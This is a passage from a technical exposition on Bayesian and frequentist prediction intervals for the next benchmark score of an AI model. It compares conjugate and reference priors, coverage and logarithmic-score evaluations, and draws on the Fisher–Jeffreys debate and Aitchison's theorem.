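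Prior (c) also shows that the predictive distribution is not always wider than the plug-in forecast. The plug-in interval from the five scores is 64 ± 4.80, more than one and a half times as long as the predictive interval, 64 ± 2.95. The predictive distribution is always wider if both forecasts use the same information. A normal curve with variance 1.76, the estimate from the prior and data together, gives 64 ± 2.60, and the t interval is longer at every level. But a prior can shorten the interval, by lowering the variance estimate, more than averaging over the parameters lengthens it. The shorter interval is an improvement only if the prior is based on real evidence. If the laboratory had measured a variance of 1 in 21 earlier runs of the same model, it would have good reason to attribute the larger scatter in the latest five to chance.

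### The link between the mean and σ

The main objection to this family is that it makes the prior standard deviation of μ proportional to σ. Under prior (a), that standard deviation is 2 percentage points if σ is 2, and 8 if σ is 8. Someone who expects a score near 60 because similar models scored near 60 has no reason to become less sure of that when the runs turn out to be noisy. Conjugacy requires the proportionality, since a normal prior for μ with a fixed variance does not lead to a normal-inverse-gamma posterior.

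The usual defence is that the link makes the prior independent of the units. If the laboratory recorded its scores as fractions instead of percentages, σ would shrink by a factor of 100 and the prior for μ would narrow with it. Moran, Ročková and George (2018) answer in *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* that Jeffreys, whom others cite for this argument, rejected such dependence between the two parameters. He wrote that in the usual estimation problem "neither gives any appreciable information about the other".

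Removing the link between μ and σ² from prior (b) shows how much it affects the forecast. Under that prior, the marginal distribution of μ is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, centre 50 and scale 2, and that of σ² is inverse-gamma with parameters 2 and 8. Suppose the laboratory keeps both distributions but makes the parameters independent. The forecast then has no closed form, but numerical integration over μ gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 57 to 69, compared with 50 to 73 under the linked prior. The interval is narrower because a wrong guess about the mean is no longer strong evidence of noisy runs.

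The prior for μ needs the heavy tails of the t distribution as well as independence. With an independent normal prior of the same centre and variance, the posterior mean of μ would be about 60, even further from the data than the 61.7 of the conjugate analysis. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) calls this an "undesirable compromise": the posterior concentrates on values between the prior and the data that neither supports. A heavy-tailed prior allows for the guess being far off, so the data can override it. The paper adds that the data should do so only if they and the model for them are trustworthy.

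A simpler remedy within the conjugate family is a smaller κ₀. If a laboratory expects σ to be about 2 and the mean to lie within 20 points of 50, its prior standard deviation for μ is about 10, which corresponds to κ₀ = 0.04. Prior (b) with this value gives 63.9 ± 5.7, so the wrong prior mean does almost no harm. The original version did badly because it gave a poor guess of the mean the weight of a full run.

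The link is a bigger problem in models with many means. Moran and colleagues consider a regression with 100 observations and 90 coefficients, only six of which differ from zero. The conjugate prior links every coefficient to σ and in effect adds 90 imaginary observations, most of which are evidence that σ is close to zero. The true variance is 3, but their formula for the posterior mean of the variance divides a residual sum of squares of about 30 by 98, which gives about 0.3. Ordinary least squares divides by 10 and is right on average. They recommend independent priors for regression, but note that this underestimation is not a problem when there is only one mean, as in the benchmark example.

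### Vague inverse-gamma priors

Another well-known criticism concerns the inverse-gamma distribution itself. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, examines the common practice of setting both of its parameters to a small number ε, such as 0.001, to express ignorance about a variance. He applies it to hierarchical models, in which observations fall into groups whose means vary around a common value, and focuses on the standard deviation between groups.

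His example is eight experiments, each in a different school, on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test scored from 200 to 800. With a uniform prior on the between-school standard deviation, the data support a range of values below 20 points, with a slight tail above. An inverse-gamma prior, though meant to be uninformative, largely determines the result. When its parameters are both 1, the posterior nearly copies the prior, which is concentrated between 0.5 and 5. Setting both to 0.001 produces an even sharper peak near zero.

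This happens because the eight true effects could all be equal. The likelihood stays well above zero as the between-school standard deviation approaches zero, so the posterior there depends on the prior, and no limit exists as ε shrinks. In contrast, the five benchmark runs have different scores, so their σ cannot be zero, and the likelihood contains a factor exp(−12/σ²) that falls to zero as σ does. Gelman says that the data usually suffice to estimate the within-group variance under any reasonable uninformative prior.

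The five runs support this, with one qualification. If κ₀ is close to zero, ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 both give 64 ± 6.2, and the two intervals differ by about a hundredth of a point. But both nearly match the interval under Minka's prior, not the reference interval, because these priors also yield five degrees of freedom. With ε = 1 the interval is 64 ± 5.0. That prior is not vague for scores in percentage points, since it is equivalent to a variance estimate of 1 with two degrees of freedom.

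For the between-group standard deviation, Gelman recommends a uniform prior when there are at least about five groups and prefers a half-t prior, a t distribution centred at zero and restricted to positive values, when there are fewer. When he keeps only three of the eight schools, the uniform prior gives the posterior an implausibly long upper tail, and a half-Cauchy prior (a half-t with one degree of freedom) with scale 25 removes most of it. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default for top-level scale parameters when a proper prior is necessary.

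The advice has continued to shift. A post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), reports a move from half-Cauchy priors to a half-normal with scale 1. A simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), found that half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. Coverage was generally similar, but the inverse-gamma intervals were shorter.

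### The case for conjugacy

A conjugate forecast is exact and can be computed with a pocket calculator. Each new run changes four parameters, and nothing else needs to be stored, which helps a system that must update thousands of forecasts at once. Anyone can also check the interval for prior (a) by recomputing it from the four parameters and the five scores.

Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, defends conjugate priors on more philosophical grounds. A forecaster who starts from a flat prior and collects data will always have a posterior in the conjugate family, and that posterior is the prior for the next batch of data. A conjugate prior is therefore one that real observations could have produced. Geyer objects to normal priors in models such as logistic regression because their tails are thinner than any finite amount of data could justify. A similar objection applies here, because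 after any finite number of runs with σ unknown, the distribution of μ is a t distribution. A normal prior for μ has thinner tails than such runs could justify. Geyer concedes that the argument depends on starting from a flat prior. It shows that conjugate priors are reasonable, but other priors may be too.

Treating the prior as imaginary data also helps a forecaster choose its parameters, which O'Reilly's textbook section describes as rather difficult when there is substantial prior information. *Inference and Decision-Making with Multiple Parameters* gives an example about chlorine by-products in tap water. From a city report, the analysts expected levels between 10 and 60 parts per billion, so they chose a prior mean of 35 and a prior standard deviation of 12.5. To choose the number of imaginary samples, they simulated measurements from the prior alone. With two samples, the 95 percent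 range was −140 to 218, but a concentration can't be negative. With 25, the range was 9 to 62, close to the one in the report.

The analysts converted a range of plausible measurements into 25 imaginary samples, although such a range gives little information about how well anyone knows the mean. The imaginary samples counted almost as much as the 28 real ones, which had a mean of 55.5. The 95 percent posterior interval for the mean level was 39.9 to 51.8, which excludes the sample mean. The probability that a new measurement would exceed the legal limit of 80 was 6 percent, compared with 15 percent under the reference prior. The chapter points out that nobody had collected the 25 samples and that water treatment might have changed since the report.

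### Forecasting without a closed form

When the prior is not conjugate, simulation replaces the formula, but drawing μ and σ² from the posterior becomes harder. Under a conjugate prior, a computer can draw σ² from its inverse-gamma distribution and then μ from a normal distribution, and each pair is independent of the others. Without conjugacy, the joint posterior usually has no standard form, but drawing one parameter given the other may still be easy.

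The Gibbs sampler uses this fact. Suppose μ has a normal prior with mean μ₀ and fixed variance τ², independent of an inverse-gamma prior for σ². Each round has three steps:

1. Given the current σ², draw μ from a normal distribution with precision 1/τ² + n/σ² and mean (μ₀/τ² + nȳ/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²).
2. Given this μ, draw σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α₀ + n/2 and β₀ + Σ(yᵢ − μ)²/2.
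3. Draw a new score from Normal(μ, σ²).

The forecaster discards the early rounds, which depend on the arbitrary starting value, and the remaining scores approximate the predictive distribution. This is one form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution using a chain of dependent draws. Other forms can handle a half-t prior on σ or almost any other prior. With only two parameters, a grid of values for μ and σ, weighted by prior times likelihood, also works.

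Simulation introduces some error. In the tap-water example, 10,000 independent draws under the conjugate prior give a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 89.8 for a new measurement, whereas the exact formula gives 2.4 to 89.3. A Gibbs sampler usually needs more draws for the same accuracy because its draws depend on one another. The error is small compared with the effect of the prior, and more computing time reduces it further.

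The same chapter corrects its earlier prior using a Gibbs sampler. It treats the number of imaginary samples as unknown, rather than fixing it at 25, and draws it in an extra step. This makes the prior for μ, given σ, a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The chapter also switches to the reference prior for σ². The middle half of the posterior for the number of imaginary samples then lies between 2.5 and 12.7, and the interval for the mean level becomes 45.6 to 64.2, which includes the sample mean.

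## How often each interval contains the next observation

The t interval of 56.6 to 71.4 comes from a Bayesian argument, but testing it requires no prior. With μ and σ fixed, each repetition of the test consists of drawing five runs and then a sixth, computing the interval from the first five, and checking whether it contains the sixth. Over many repetitions, the nominal 95 percent t interval contains the sixth run exactly 95 percent of the time, compared with only 85 percent for the plug-in interval.

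### Why the t interval has exact coverage

The proof concerns the ratio

T = (ỹ − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/n)).

With μ and σ fixed, the next score ỹ has variance σ² and the sample mean ȳ has variance σ²/n. The two are independent and both have mean μ, so ỹ − ȳ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²(1 + 1/n), whatever the value of μ.

The denominator requires the distribution of s. The standardized scores zᵢ = (yᵢ − μ)/σ are n independent standard normal quantities, and together they are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Their joint density depends only on the distance of that point from the origin, so after any rotation of the axes the new coordinates are again independent and standard normal. Choose a rotation whose first axis points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The first new coordinate is then √n·z̄. A rotation preserves the total sum of squares, so the squares of the other n −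 1 coordinates add up to

Σzᵢ² − n·z̄² = (n − 1)s²/σ².

This quantity therefore has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of ȳ. It is also independent of ỹ, which comes from a separate run.

Dividing the numerator and denominator of T by σ√(1 + 1/n) leaves a standard normal quantity over the square root of an independent chi-squared quantity divided by its degrees of freedom. By definition, this ratio has a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 5, T lies between −2.776 and 2.776 with probability 0.95, so the interval ȳ ± 2.776 s√1.2 contains ỹ with probability 0.95, whatever μ and σ are.

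T is called a pivot because its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameters. In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021) call a method exact if its coverage equals the stated level for every value of the parameters. They note that some others, especially in nonparametric statistics, use "exact" to mean that coverage is at least the stated level.

A laboratory might forecast the next score of a different AI model on a different benchmark every week, with a new μ and σ each time. In the long run, 95 percent of its t intervals would still contain the next score, provided that the scores are normal.

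The Bayesian derivation gives T the same distribution, but with ȳ and s fixed and μ and σ varying. Tian and colleagues prove that this agreement extends to every location-scale family, a set of distributions obtained by shifting and stretching one curve. For all of them, the reference prior (1/σ in terms of μ and σ) gives prediction bounds with exact coverage. The interval's formula depends on the curve, so the t interval is exact only for normal data.

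### The history of the interval

R. A. Fisher published the interval in 1935 without using a prior. He objected to flat priors as descriptions of ignorance because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another (Zabell 2022, *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*). He instead used the fiducial argument, which transfers the randomness of the data to the parameters. In the simplest case, an observation x equals μ plus a standard normal error, so μ equals x minus the error. Fisher continued to treat the error as standard normal after x was observed, which gives μ a distribution centred on x.

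Tian and colleagues trace the interval's history after Fisher. Also in 1935, Baker considered the mean of a future sample and implicitly gave Fisher's interval its repeated-sampling interpretation. Wilks used the same formula in 1941 for limits that would "include on the average a proportion a of the universe between them". In 1953 Proschan derived the interval again and proposed the name "prediction interval", since "confidence interval" usually refers to a population parameter. A 1964 paper by Thatcher still used "confidence limit for the prediction", and "prediction interval" became common in engineering and applied statistics journals only from the late 1960s.

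### The coverage of the plug-in interval

The pivot also gives the exact coverage of the plug-in interval ȳ ± 1.96s, which contains the next score whenever T lies within ±1.96/√(1 + 1/n). For five runs the limits are ±1.789, and a t distribution with four degrees of freedom has 85.2 percent of its area between them. The table shows the coverage, in percent, of four nominal 95 percent intervals. The σ⁻³ prior is the one Minka uses, written in terms of μ and σ².

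| Runs (n) | Plug-in, variance divided by n | Plug-in, variance divided by n − 1 | σ⁻³ prior | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.9 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 95 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 95 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 85.2 | 91.7 | 95 |
| 10 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95 |
| 30 | 93.2 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 95 |
| 100 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 95 |

With five runs, the plug-in interval misses the next score about three times as often as its stated coverage implies. Uncertainty about the mean accounts for only a small part of this, because coverage would be 93 percent if σ were known. Dividing the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1 lowers coverage by almost another four percentage points. This mistake is easy to make because the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance uses n, as does some software by default.

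Under the reference prior, 85.2 percent is also the posterior predictive probability that the sixth score will fall in the plug-in interval from 59.2 to 68.8, given the five scores already recorded.

For large n, the shortfall in coverage is about 0.39/n. The product of the two widening factors derived earlier exceeds 1 by about (3 + z²)/(4n), where z is 1.96, so the plug-in interval is too short at each end by about z(3 + z²)/(4n) standard deviations. Multiplying this by the height of the normal curve at z, 0.058, and doubling it to count both ends gives 0.39/n. The approximate loss is 0.4 percentage points for a hundred runs and 3.9 for ten, where the true loss is 4.4.

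An error proportional to 1/n is typical of plug-in intervals for other models too, under the regularity conditions that Tian and colleagues cite. A method published by Beran in 1990, the calibration bootstrap, reduces it to the order of 1/n². It uses simulation to find out how far the plug-in interval falls short, then raises the nominal level to compensate. For the five runs, each round has three steps:

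1. Draw five scores and a sixth from a normal distribution with mean 64 and variance 6.
2. Fit a new plug-in curve to the first five simulated scores.
3. Record the probability that this curve gives to values below the sixth.

The middle 95 percent of the recorded probabilities lies between about 0.0012 and 0.9988. If the plug-in curve were correct, it would lie between 0.025 and 0.975. The forecaster therefore needs a plug-in interval with a nominal level of about 99.8 percent to get 95 percent coverage. That interval is 64 ± 7.45, the same as the t interval.

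The agreement is exact here, apart from simulation error, because the recorded probability depends only on the pivot, whose distribution is the same under the estimated parameters as under the true ones. Calibration is more useful for models without a pivot, such as the gamma distribution, where no simple formula is available.

Another use of the bootstrap averages the plug-in curves from the simulated samples, much as the Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior. The simulated sample variances average 6, whereas the posterior mean of σ² is 12, so the averaged curve is still too narrow. Tian and colleagues show that its coverage error generally remains of order 1/n.

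### The third observation

The earlier check with scores of 62 and 65, where the t forecast gave the required probability of 1/3 that a third score falls between them, works for any pair. If the first two scores are a distance d apart, the sample standard deviation is d/√2 and the scale of the t distribution is d√3/2. Each observation therefore lies 1/√3 scale units from the centre. For one degree of freedom, the probability between them is

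(2/π) · arctan(1/√3) = 1/3.

The distance d cancels, so the answer would be the same for scores of 40 and 90. The plug-in figure of 52 percent is also the same for every pair.

Jeffreys used this problem in a 1932 paper on the theory of errors and least squares to argue for the reference prior. He postulated that, given the first two observations, the third falls between them with probability 1/3, whatever their values, and showed that only the prior 1/σ satisfies this.

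Fisher attacked the argument in 1933 by integrating over all the values that the observations could take. The resulting average probability is 1/3 under any proper prior, so it gives no reason to choose 1/σ. For a known σ, the probability that the third score falls between the first two depends on how far apart they are, and it averages 1/3 over all pairs. If σ is 2.45, the probability is 13 percent when the first two scores are one point apart and 68 percent when they are six points apart.

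Jeffreys replied that the integration involved a "fundamental confusion", since his probability was conditional on the two observations actually made. Geisser (1978), in *Contributions of Sir Harold Jeffreys to Bayesian Inference*, thinks Jeffreys lost the polemical exchange, whatever the merits of his arguments. Lane (1980), in *Fisher, Jeffreys, and the Nature of Probability*, says that Fisher failed to understand some parts of the Bayesian theory. According to Aldrich (2005), in *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*, Jeffreys produced a full Bayesian treatment of statistics after the controversy.

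Jeffreys conceded part of the point in the second edition of *Theory of Probability*. He explained that he had taken the value 1/3 from the case where μ and σ are given and carried it over to the case where the observations are given. He wrote that it is reasonable to require the same probability for every pair of observations, but that priors proportional to other powers of σ also meet this requirement, with constants other than 1/3, so the postulate needs further justification. He kept the reference prior, 1/σ, on other grounds and proved the converse, that under this prior the probability is 1/3 for every location-scale family.

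The third-observation problem is therefore a good check on the reference prior, but not an independent proof of it. A proper prior that favours certain values of σ can give a probability other than 1/3 for a particular pair without violating exchangeability. For example, if σ is probably about 2 and two scores are 20 points apart, the third is likely to fall between them.

### Other uninformative priors

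The reference prior and Minka's prior both belong to the family of priors on μ and σ proportional to σ⁻ᵏ. Each prior in this family gives a predictive t distribution with n + k − 2 degrees of freedom. The next table shows how the choice of k affects the results for the five runs.

| Prior on μ and σ | Degrees of freedom | 95 percent interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ (flat in σ²) | 2 | 64 ± 16.3 | 99.6% |
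| 1 (flat in σ) | 3 | 64 ± 9.9 | 97.9% |
| 1/σ (reference) | 4 | 64 ± 7.45 | 95% |
| 1/σ² (Minka) | 5 | 64 ± 6.2 | 91.7% |

The first two rows illustrate Fisher's objection to flat priors. One prior gives an interval 1.6 times as long as the other, although both might seem to express ignorance about the scatter. The reference prior avoids this particular problem because it has the same form whether it is written in terms of σ, σ² or 1/σ.

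With only two observations, the choice of prior matters even more. Minka's prior raises the probability that the third observation falls between them from 1/3 to 1/2. Under a prior flat in σ, the predictive density has infinite total area, and Jeffreys assigned this event a probability of 0. He argued that vague knowledge about σ should not change a forecast this much. If a forecaster knows only that σ lies in a wide range, it is better to cut off the reference prior at the ends of that range than to change the power of σ. This cutoff has almost no effect unless the gap between the observations is close to one of the limits.

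Based on these figures, the reference prior is the better choice for a default interval with the stated coverage. Its advantage over Minka's prior shrinks to 1.4 percentage points with ten runs and about 0.1 with a hundred.

### What exact coverage does not promise

The 95 percent figure is an average over samples. Some samples have a small s by chance, so their intervals are too short. For five runs with a given s, the chance that the t interval contains the next score is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ±2.776 s/σ. This is 99.4 percent if s equals σ, but only 83 percent if s is half of σ.

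The interval contains the next score 99.7 percent of the time in the half of samples with the larger values of s, and about 90 percent of the time in the other half. In the 9 percent of samples where s is less than half of σ, coverage is only about 71 percent, and these samples account for more than half of all misses.

When a laboratory uses one interval for many future runs, the share of scores that fall inside it depends on how close ȳ and s happened to be to μ and σ. The share of the next thousand scores between 56.6 and 71.4 therefore need not be 95 percent. In roughly a quarter of samples of five, the interval contains less than 95 percent of the population, and in most of the others it contains more. The 95 percent coverage holds, in Wilks's phrase, "on the average." A laboratory that wants an interval likely to contain at least 95 percent of all future runs needs a longer one, called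 a tolerance interval.

Exact coverage also does not determine which interval to use. Hinkley (1976), in *On Predictive Inference*, points out that many different regions can have the required coverage for every value of the parameters. For example, a forecaster could discard the last three runs and apply the t formula to 62 and 65 alone, which gives 63.5 ± 33.0. This rule has exactly 95 percent coverage, but it wastes most of the data.

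A stranger example is the set of all scores except those between about 63.8 and 64.2. The excluded scores are the ones closest to the sample mean, where T is within ±0.067, and they have a total probability of 5 percent. The rule therefore has exactly 95 percent coverage, even though it leaves out the most likely scores. Hinkley describes a way to construct prediction regions from hypothesis tests, and this region would result from a test designed to detect a new observation unusually close to the sample mean. Choosing a region therefore requires another criterion besides coverage, such as keeping the interval short or including the most probable values.

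### Two readings of 95 percent

In the frequentist interpretation, the 95 percent is a property of the rule that produced the interval. Before the laboratory runs the model, there is a 95 percent chance that the interval will contain the sixth score. Once the five scores are known, the interval is fixed, and its chance of containing the sixth could be, for example, 99 percent or 80 percent, depending on the unknown μ and σ.

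In the Bayesian reading, the sixth score has a 95 percent probability of lying between 56.6 and 71.4, given the five observed scores and the reference prior. A forecaster usually wants this probability, but it depends on the prior.

The two readings agree numerically even though samples with a small s/σ have lower coverage. The forecaster sees s but not s/σ, and under the reference prior the value of s gives no information about that ratio. A sample standard deviation of 2.45 could be a low value from a σ of 5 or a high value from a σ of 1.5. The posterior distribution averages over the possible ratios with the same weights for every value of s.

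Knowledge about σ breaks this symmetry. Suppose the laboratory has also run a comparable model 21 times, with a sample variance of 25, and has good reason to think that the two models have the same σ. The ratio of the five-run variance to the earlier one would then be as low as 6/25 only about 9 percent of the time. Combining the two sums of squares gives 524 with 24 degrees of freedom, so the estimate of σ² is 21.8 and the interval for the sixth run becomes 64 ± 10.6.

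If the models share σ, the rules that produce this interval and the original 64 ± 7.45 both have exactly 95 percent coverage. But the original rule does not use evidence that the five scores lie unusually close together. A Bayesian would use the longer interval because it conditions on all the runs, and a frequentist could also choose it by pooling the two variance estimates.

With an informative prior, the two readings can give different numbers. Prior (c) above, which is centered on a mean of 64 and a variance of about 1, produces intervals with about 96 percent coverage if μ is 64 and σ² is 1. If σ² is 6 instead, coverage falls to about 73 percent. Coverage averages exactly 95 percent when μ and σ² are drawn from the prior. A reader who trusts the prior can therefore accept the 95 percent figure, but one who doubts it has no guarantee of that coverage at the actual values of μ and σ².

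## Comparing whole forecasts by logarithmic score

A coverage test checks only one interval of the distribution, so a rule that leaves out the most likely values can pass it. The logarithmic score evaluates the whole forecast by the density it assigned to the value that occurred.

### The logarithmic score

If a forecast has density q and the next benchmark score is ỹ, its logarithmic score is ln q(ỹ), and higher is better. Natural logarithms give the score in nats, and a lead of one nat means that the better forecast gave the outcome a density about 2.7 times as high. For the sixth benchmark run, the two forecasts would score as follows.

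| Sixth score | Plug-in | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −1.81 | −1.97 |
| 66 | −2.15 | −2.29 |
| 68 | −3.15 | −3.07 |
| 70 | −4.81 | −4.00 |
| 74 | −10.15 | −5.71 |

The plug-in forecast does better if the sixth score is within about 3.6 points of 64, but never by more than 0.16 nats. Outside that range, there is no limit to how much worse it can do, because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the centre.

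### Kullback–Leibler divergence

One outcome says little about a forecast, so the comparison needs an average over all the outcomes that could occur. If p is the true density, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(ỹ) ln[p(ỹ)/q(ỹ)] dỹ.

The average of ln(p/q) under the true density p is the average number of nats by which the forecast q scores worse than p. It is never negative. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the average of ln(q/p) under p is at most ∫q − ∫p = 0, with equality only if the two densities coincide.

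For two normal distributions with the same mean, true variance σ² and forecast variance v, the divergence is ½ ln(v/σ²) + σ²/(2v) − ½. With a forecast variance of 6 and a true variance of 24, the forecast standard deviation is half the true one and the divergence is 0.81 nats. If the true variance is 1.5 instead, the forecast standard deviation is twice the true one and the divergence is 0.32 nats. The divergence is larger when the forecast standard deviation is too small than when it is too large by the same factor.

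In practice p is unknown, but we can still compare two forecasts. The term ln p is the same for both and cancels, so the difference in divergence is the difference in expected logarithmic score, which we can estimate from past outcomes.

### Aitchison's theorem

Aitchison (1975) asked which forecast has the smallest expected divergence. His answer was the posterior predictive distribution, provided that the divergence is also averaged over the prior. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, describe the plug-in forecast as the conventional wisdom until then.

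Write θ for the parameters, here μ and σ, and suppose that a proper prior π(θ) generates θ, which then generates both the data y and the new score ỹ. Let q(ỹ | y) be any forecast based on the data. Its average divergence minus that of the posterior predictive distribution is

∫∫∫ π(θ) p(y | θ) p(ỹ | θ) ln[p(ỹ | y) / q(ỹ | y)] dθ dỹ dy,

because the true density p(ỹ | θ) cancels inside the logarithm. What is left in the logarithm does not contain θ. Integrating the other factors over θ gives p(y) p(ỹ | y), so the difference equals

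∫ p(y) · D(p(· | y) ‖ q(· | y)) dy.

This is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. Any other forecast scores worse on average than the posterior predictive distribution, by exactly its divergence from that distribution.

The proof uses nothing specific to the normal model. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) states the theorem for proper priors, and the reference prior is improper. But the same cancellation works when the data are held fixed, and then only the posterior must be proper. So, given the five scores and the reference prior, the t distribution has the smallest posterior expected divergence of all forecasts.

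George and colleagues also report a simpler argument that Akaike made in 1978. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so a forecast that averages many normal curves scores, on average, at least as well as one of those curves drawn at random. For five runs, a normal curve that uses one posterior draw of μ and σ has an expected divergence of 0.80 nats, compared with 0.22 nats for the average of all such curves.

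### The normal model

Aitchison proved that, when σ is known, the predictive distribution is better than the plug-in forecast at every value of μ, which the theorem alone does not establish. With σ known, the plug-in forecast has the correct variance and is wrong only in its mean, so its expected divergence is 1/(2n). The predictive distribution, with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), has an expected divergence of ½ ln(1 + 1/n), which is smaller for every n and does not depend on μ. With five runs, the expected divergences are 0.100 and 0.091, so the gain is very small.

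Marchand and Sadeghkhani (2017), in *On predictive density estimation with additional information*, compare the benefits of widening the predictive density and centring it better. They predict from one observation with known variance and a second observation from a population whose mean is no higher than the first's. In their calculations, failing to widen the density worsens the forecast more than using an inefficient estimate of the mean.

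When σ is unknown, the gain is much larger. The divergence of the plug-in forecast for given ȳ and s is

ln(s/σ) + [σ² + (ȳ − μ)²] / (2s²) − ½.

Over repeated samples of five, ln(s/σ) averages −0.135. The ratio σ²/s² averages (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2, and multiplying by 1.2 to account for the error in the mean gives 2.4. The second term is half of this, so it averages 1.2, and the expected divergence is −0.135 + 1.2 − 0.5, or 0.565 nats.

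For the t distribution the corresponding average depends on the pivot T from the coverage proof. With ψ for the derivative of ln Γ, it is

½ ln(1 + 1/n) + ½ψ((n − 1)/2) + (n/2)[ψ(n/2) − ψ((n − 1)/2)] − ln[Γ(n/2)/Γ((n − 1)/2)] − ½.

For five runs this is 0.219 nats. Neither figure depends on μ or σ, so the t forecast has the lower expected divergence whatever their values. The gap is 0.346 nats, so the t distribution gives the next score a density about 41 percent higher on average, using the geometric mean. Over ten forecasts from separate sets of five runs, this average advantage compounds to a factor of about 32.

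The next table includes a third forecast, the normal curve with the same mean and variance as the t distribution. Among normal forecasts whose variance is a fixed multiple of s², this one has the smallest expected divergence. Okudo and Komaki (2022), in *Predictive densities for multivariate normal models based on extended models*, also match means and variances to get simple forecasts for models with many means, where the exact predictive distribution is often awkward to compute.

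| Runs (n) | Plug-in, variance s² | Normal with matched variance | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | none | 0.680 |
| 3 | infinite | none | 0.397 |
| 4 | 1.191 | 0.476 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.303 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| 30 | 0.0375 | 0.0347 | 0.0337 |
| 100 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |

With five runs, widening the normal curve accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the heavier tails and sharper peak of the t distribution account for the rest. Dividing the sum of squares by n instead of n − 1 makes the plug-in forecast worse, at 0.753. Minka's prior, which adds one degree of freedom, leads to 0.235, so by this measure which of the two uninformative priors we use matters far less than whether we average over the unknown parameters at all.

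By thirty runs, the differences between the forecasts hardly matter. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* shows that in large samples the leading term of the expected divergence is the same for plug-in and Bayesian forecasts. It is the number of parameters divided by 2n, or 1/n with two parameters. The plug-in forecast's disadvantage is roughly 3/n², so it shrinks much faster than the divergence.

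The same ranking appears in other models. Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential distributions for non-Bayesian predictive fit*, cites work by Aitchison, Murray and Ng in which the plug-in forecast often has a higher expected divergence at every parameter value than the forecast from a vague prior. In his own example, a gamma distribution with known shape, Kuboki corrects one of Aitchison's formulas. With the correction, the forecast based on Jeffreys's prior has the smallest expected divergence among the forecasts from a family of vague priors.

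### Why two or three runs give an infinite figure

Three runs might score 63.9, 64.0 and 64.1, which gives s = 0.1. If the fourth run scores 62, it lies 20 standard deviations from the centre of the plug-in curve, and that curve's logarithmic score is about −199. The t distribution has a scale of only 0.115, but its tails are so heavy that its logarithmic score is −6.4.

Such samples are rare, but common enough to make the expected divergence infinite. With three runs, the probability that s is less than a small fraction ε of σ is about ε², while the divergence grows like 1/ε². Each time s halves, the divergence quadruples and the probability falls to a quarter, so every halving adds about 0.9 nats to the expected divergence. With two runs, very small values of s are more common still, and each halving adds more than the one before.

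Multiplying s² by a constant would not help, because the result can still be arbitrarily close to zero. With four runs, small values of s are rare enough for the average to be finite, although it is more than four times that of the t distribution. Simulating the case of two or three runs would always give a finite average, but it would keep jumping upward as new extreme samples appeared.

### Minka's classification experiment

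A better logarithmic score is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Minka tested this with a classifier that decides which of two normal populations produced a new observation. The classifier uses only a training sample from each population and the fact that the two are equally likely. It picks the population whose forecast density is higher at the new observation.

Sample size can change the decision. Suppose model A is the one with five runs, and model B has a mean of 77 over a hundred runs, with the same sample variance of 6. An unlabelled run scores 71. The plug-in forecasts favour B, because 71 is six points from B's mean and seven from A's. The predictive distributions favour A, with a density of 0.0117 compared with 0.0088, because the spread of A's scores is much less certain.

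Minka compared four methods. Two used plug-in normal curves, with the sum of squares divided by n (maximum likelihood) or by n − 1. The third used the exact t distribution under his prior, and the fourth used a normal curve with the t distribution's variance. The observations had several dimensions and came from two populations, one with a mean of 0 in every dimension and the other with a mean of 1. He drew the populations' covariance matrices at random. For each pair of training samples, he generated 50,000 test observations to measure the error rates.

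Minka measured what share of the gap between maximum likelihood and the best possible classifier each method closed, averaged over 20 pairs of populations. When the training samples were of equal size, the exact Bayesian forecast did best, followed by the widened normal curve and then the n − 1 plug-in. The differences were larger when one sample was twice the size of the other. He concludes that the Bayesian forecast is preferable, especially with many dimensions and with small or uneven samples, but that the difference is negligible with large samples.

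The four methods rank in the same order as they do by expected divergence in the one-dimensional calculation. But the measure is relative, so closing half of the gap might prevent many errors or very few. The populations were also exactly normal, which favours all four methods, and the results don't show how they would rank on real data.

### The reversed divergence

D(p‖q) averages over outcomes from the true distribution p, while D(q‖p) averages over outcomes from the forecast q. D(q‖p) therefore heavily penalizes a forecast for putting probability where the true density is very low, but barely penalizes it for missing outcomes that occur.

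Under this loss, the best Bayesian forecast is proportional to the exponential of the posterior average of ln p(ỹ | θ), so it averages log densities instead of densities. Marchand and Sadeghkhani show that for exponential families, a broad class of models, this forecast is always a plug-in density, a result they credit to Yanagimoto and Ohnishi (2009).

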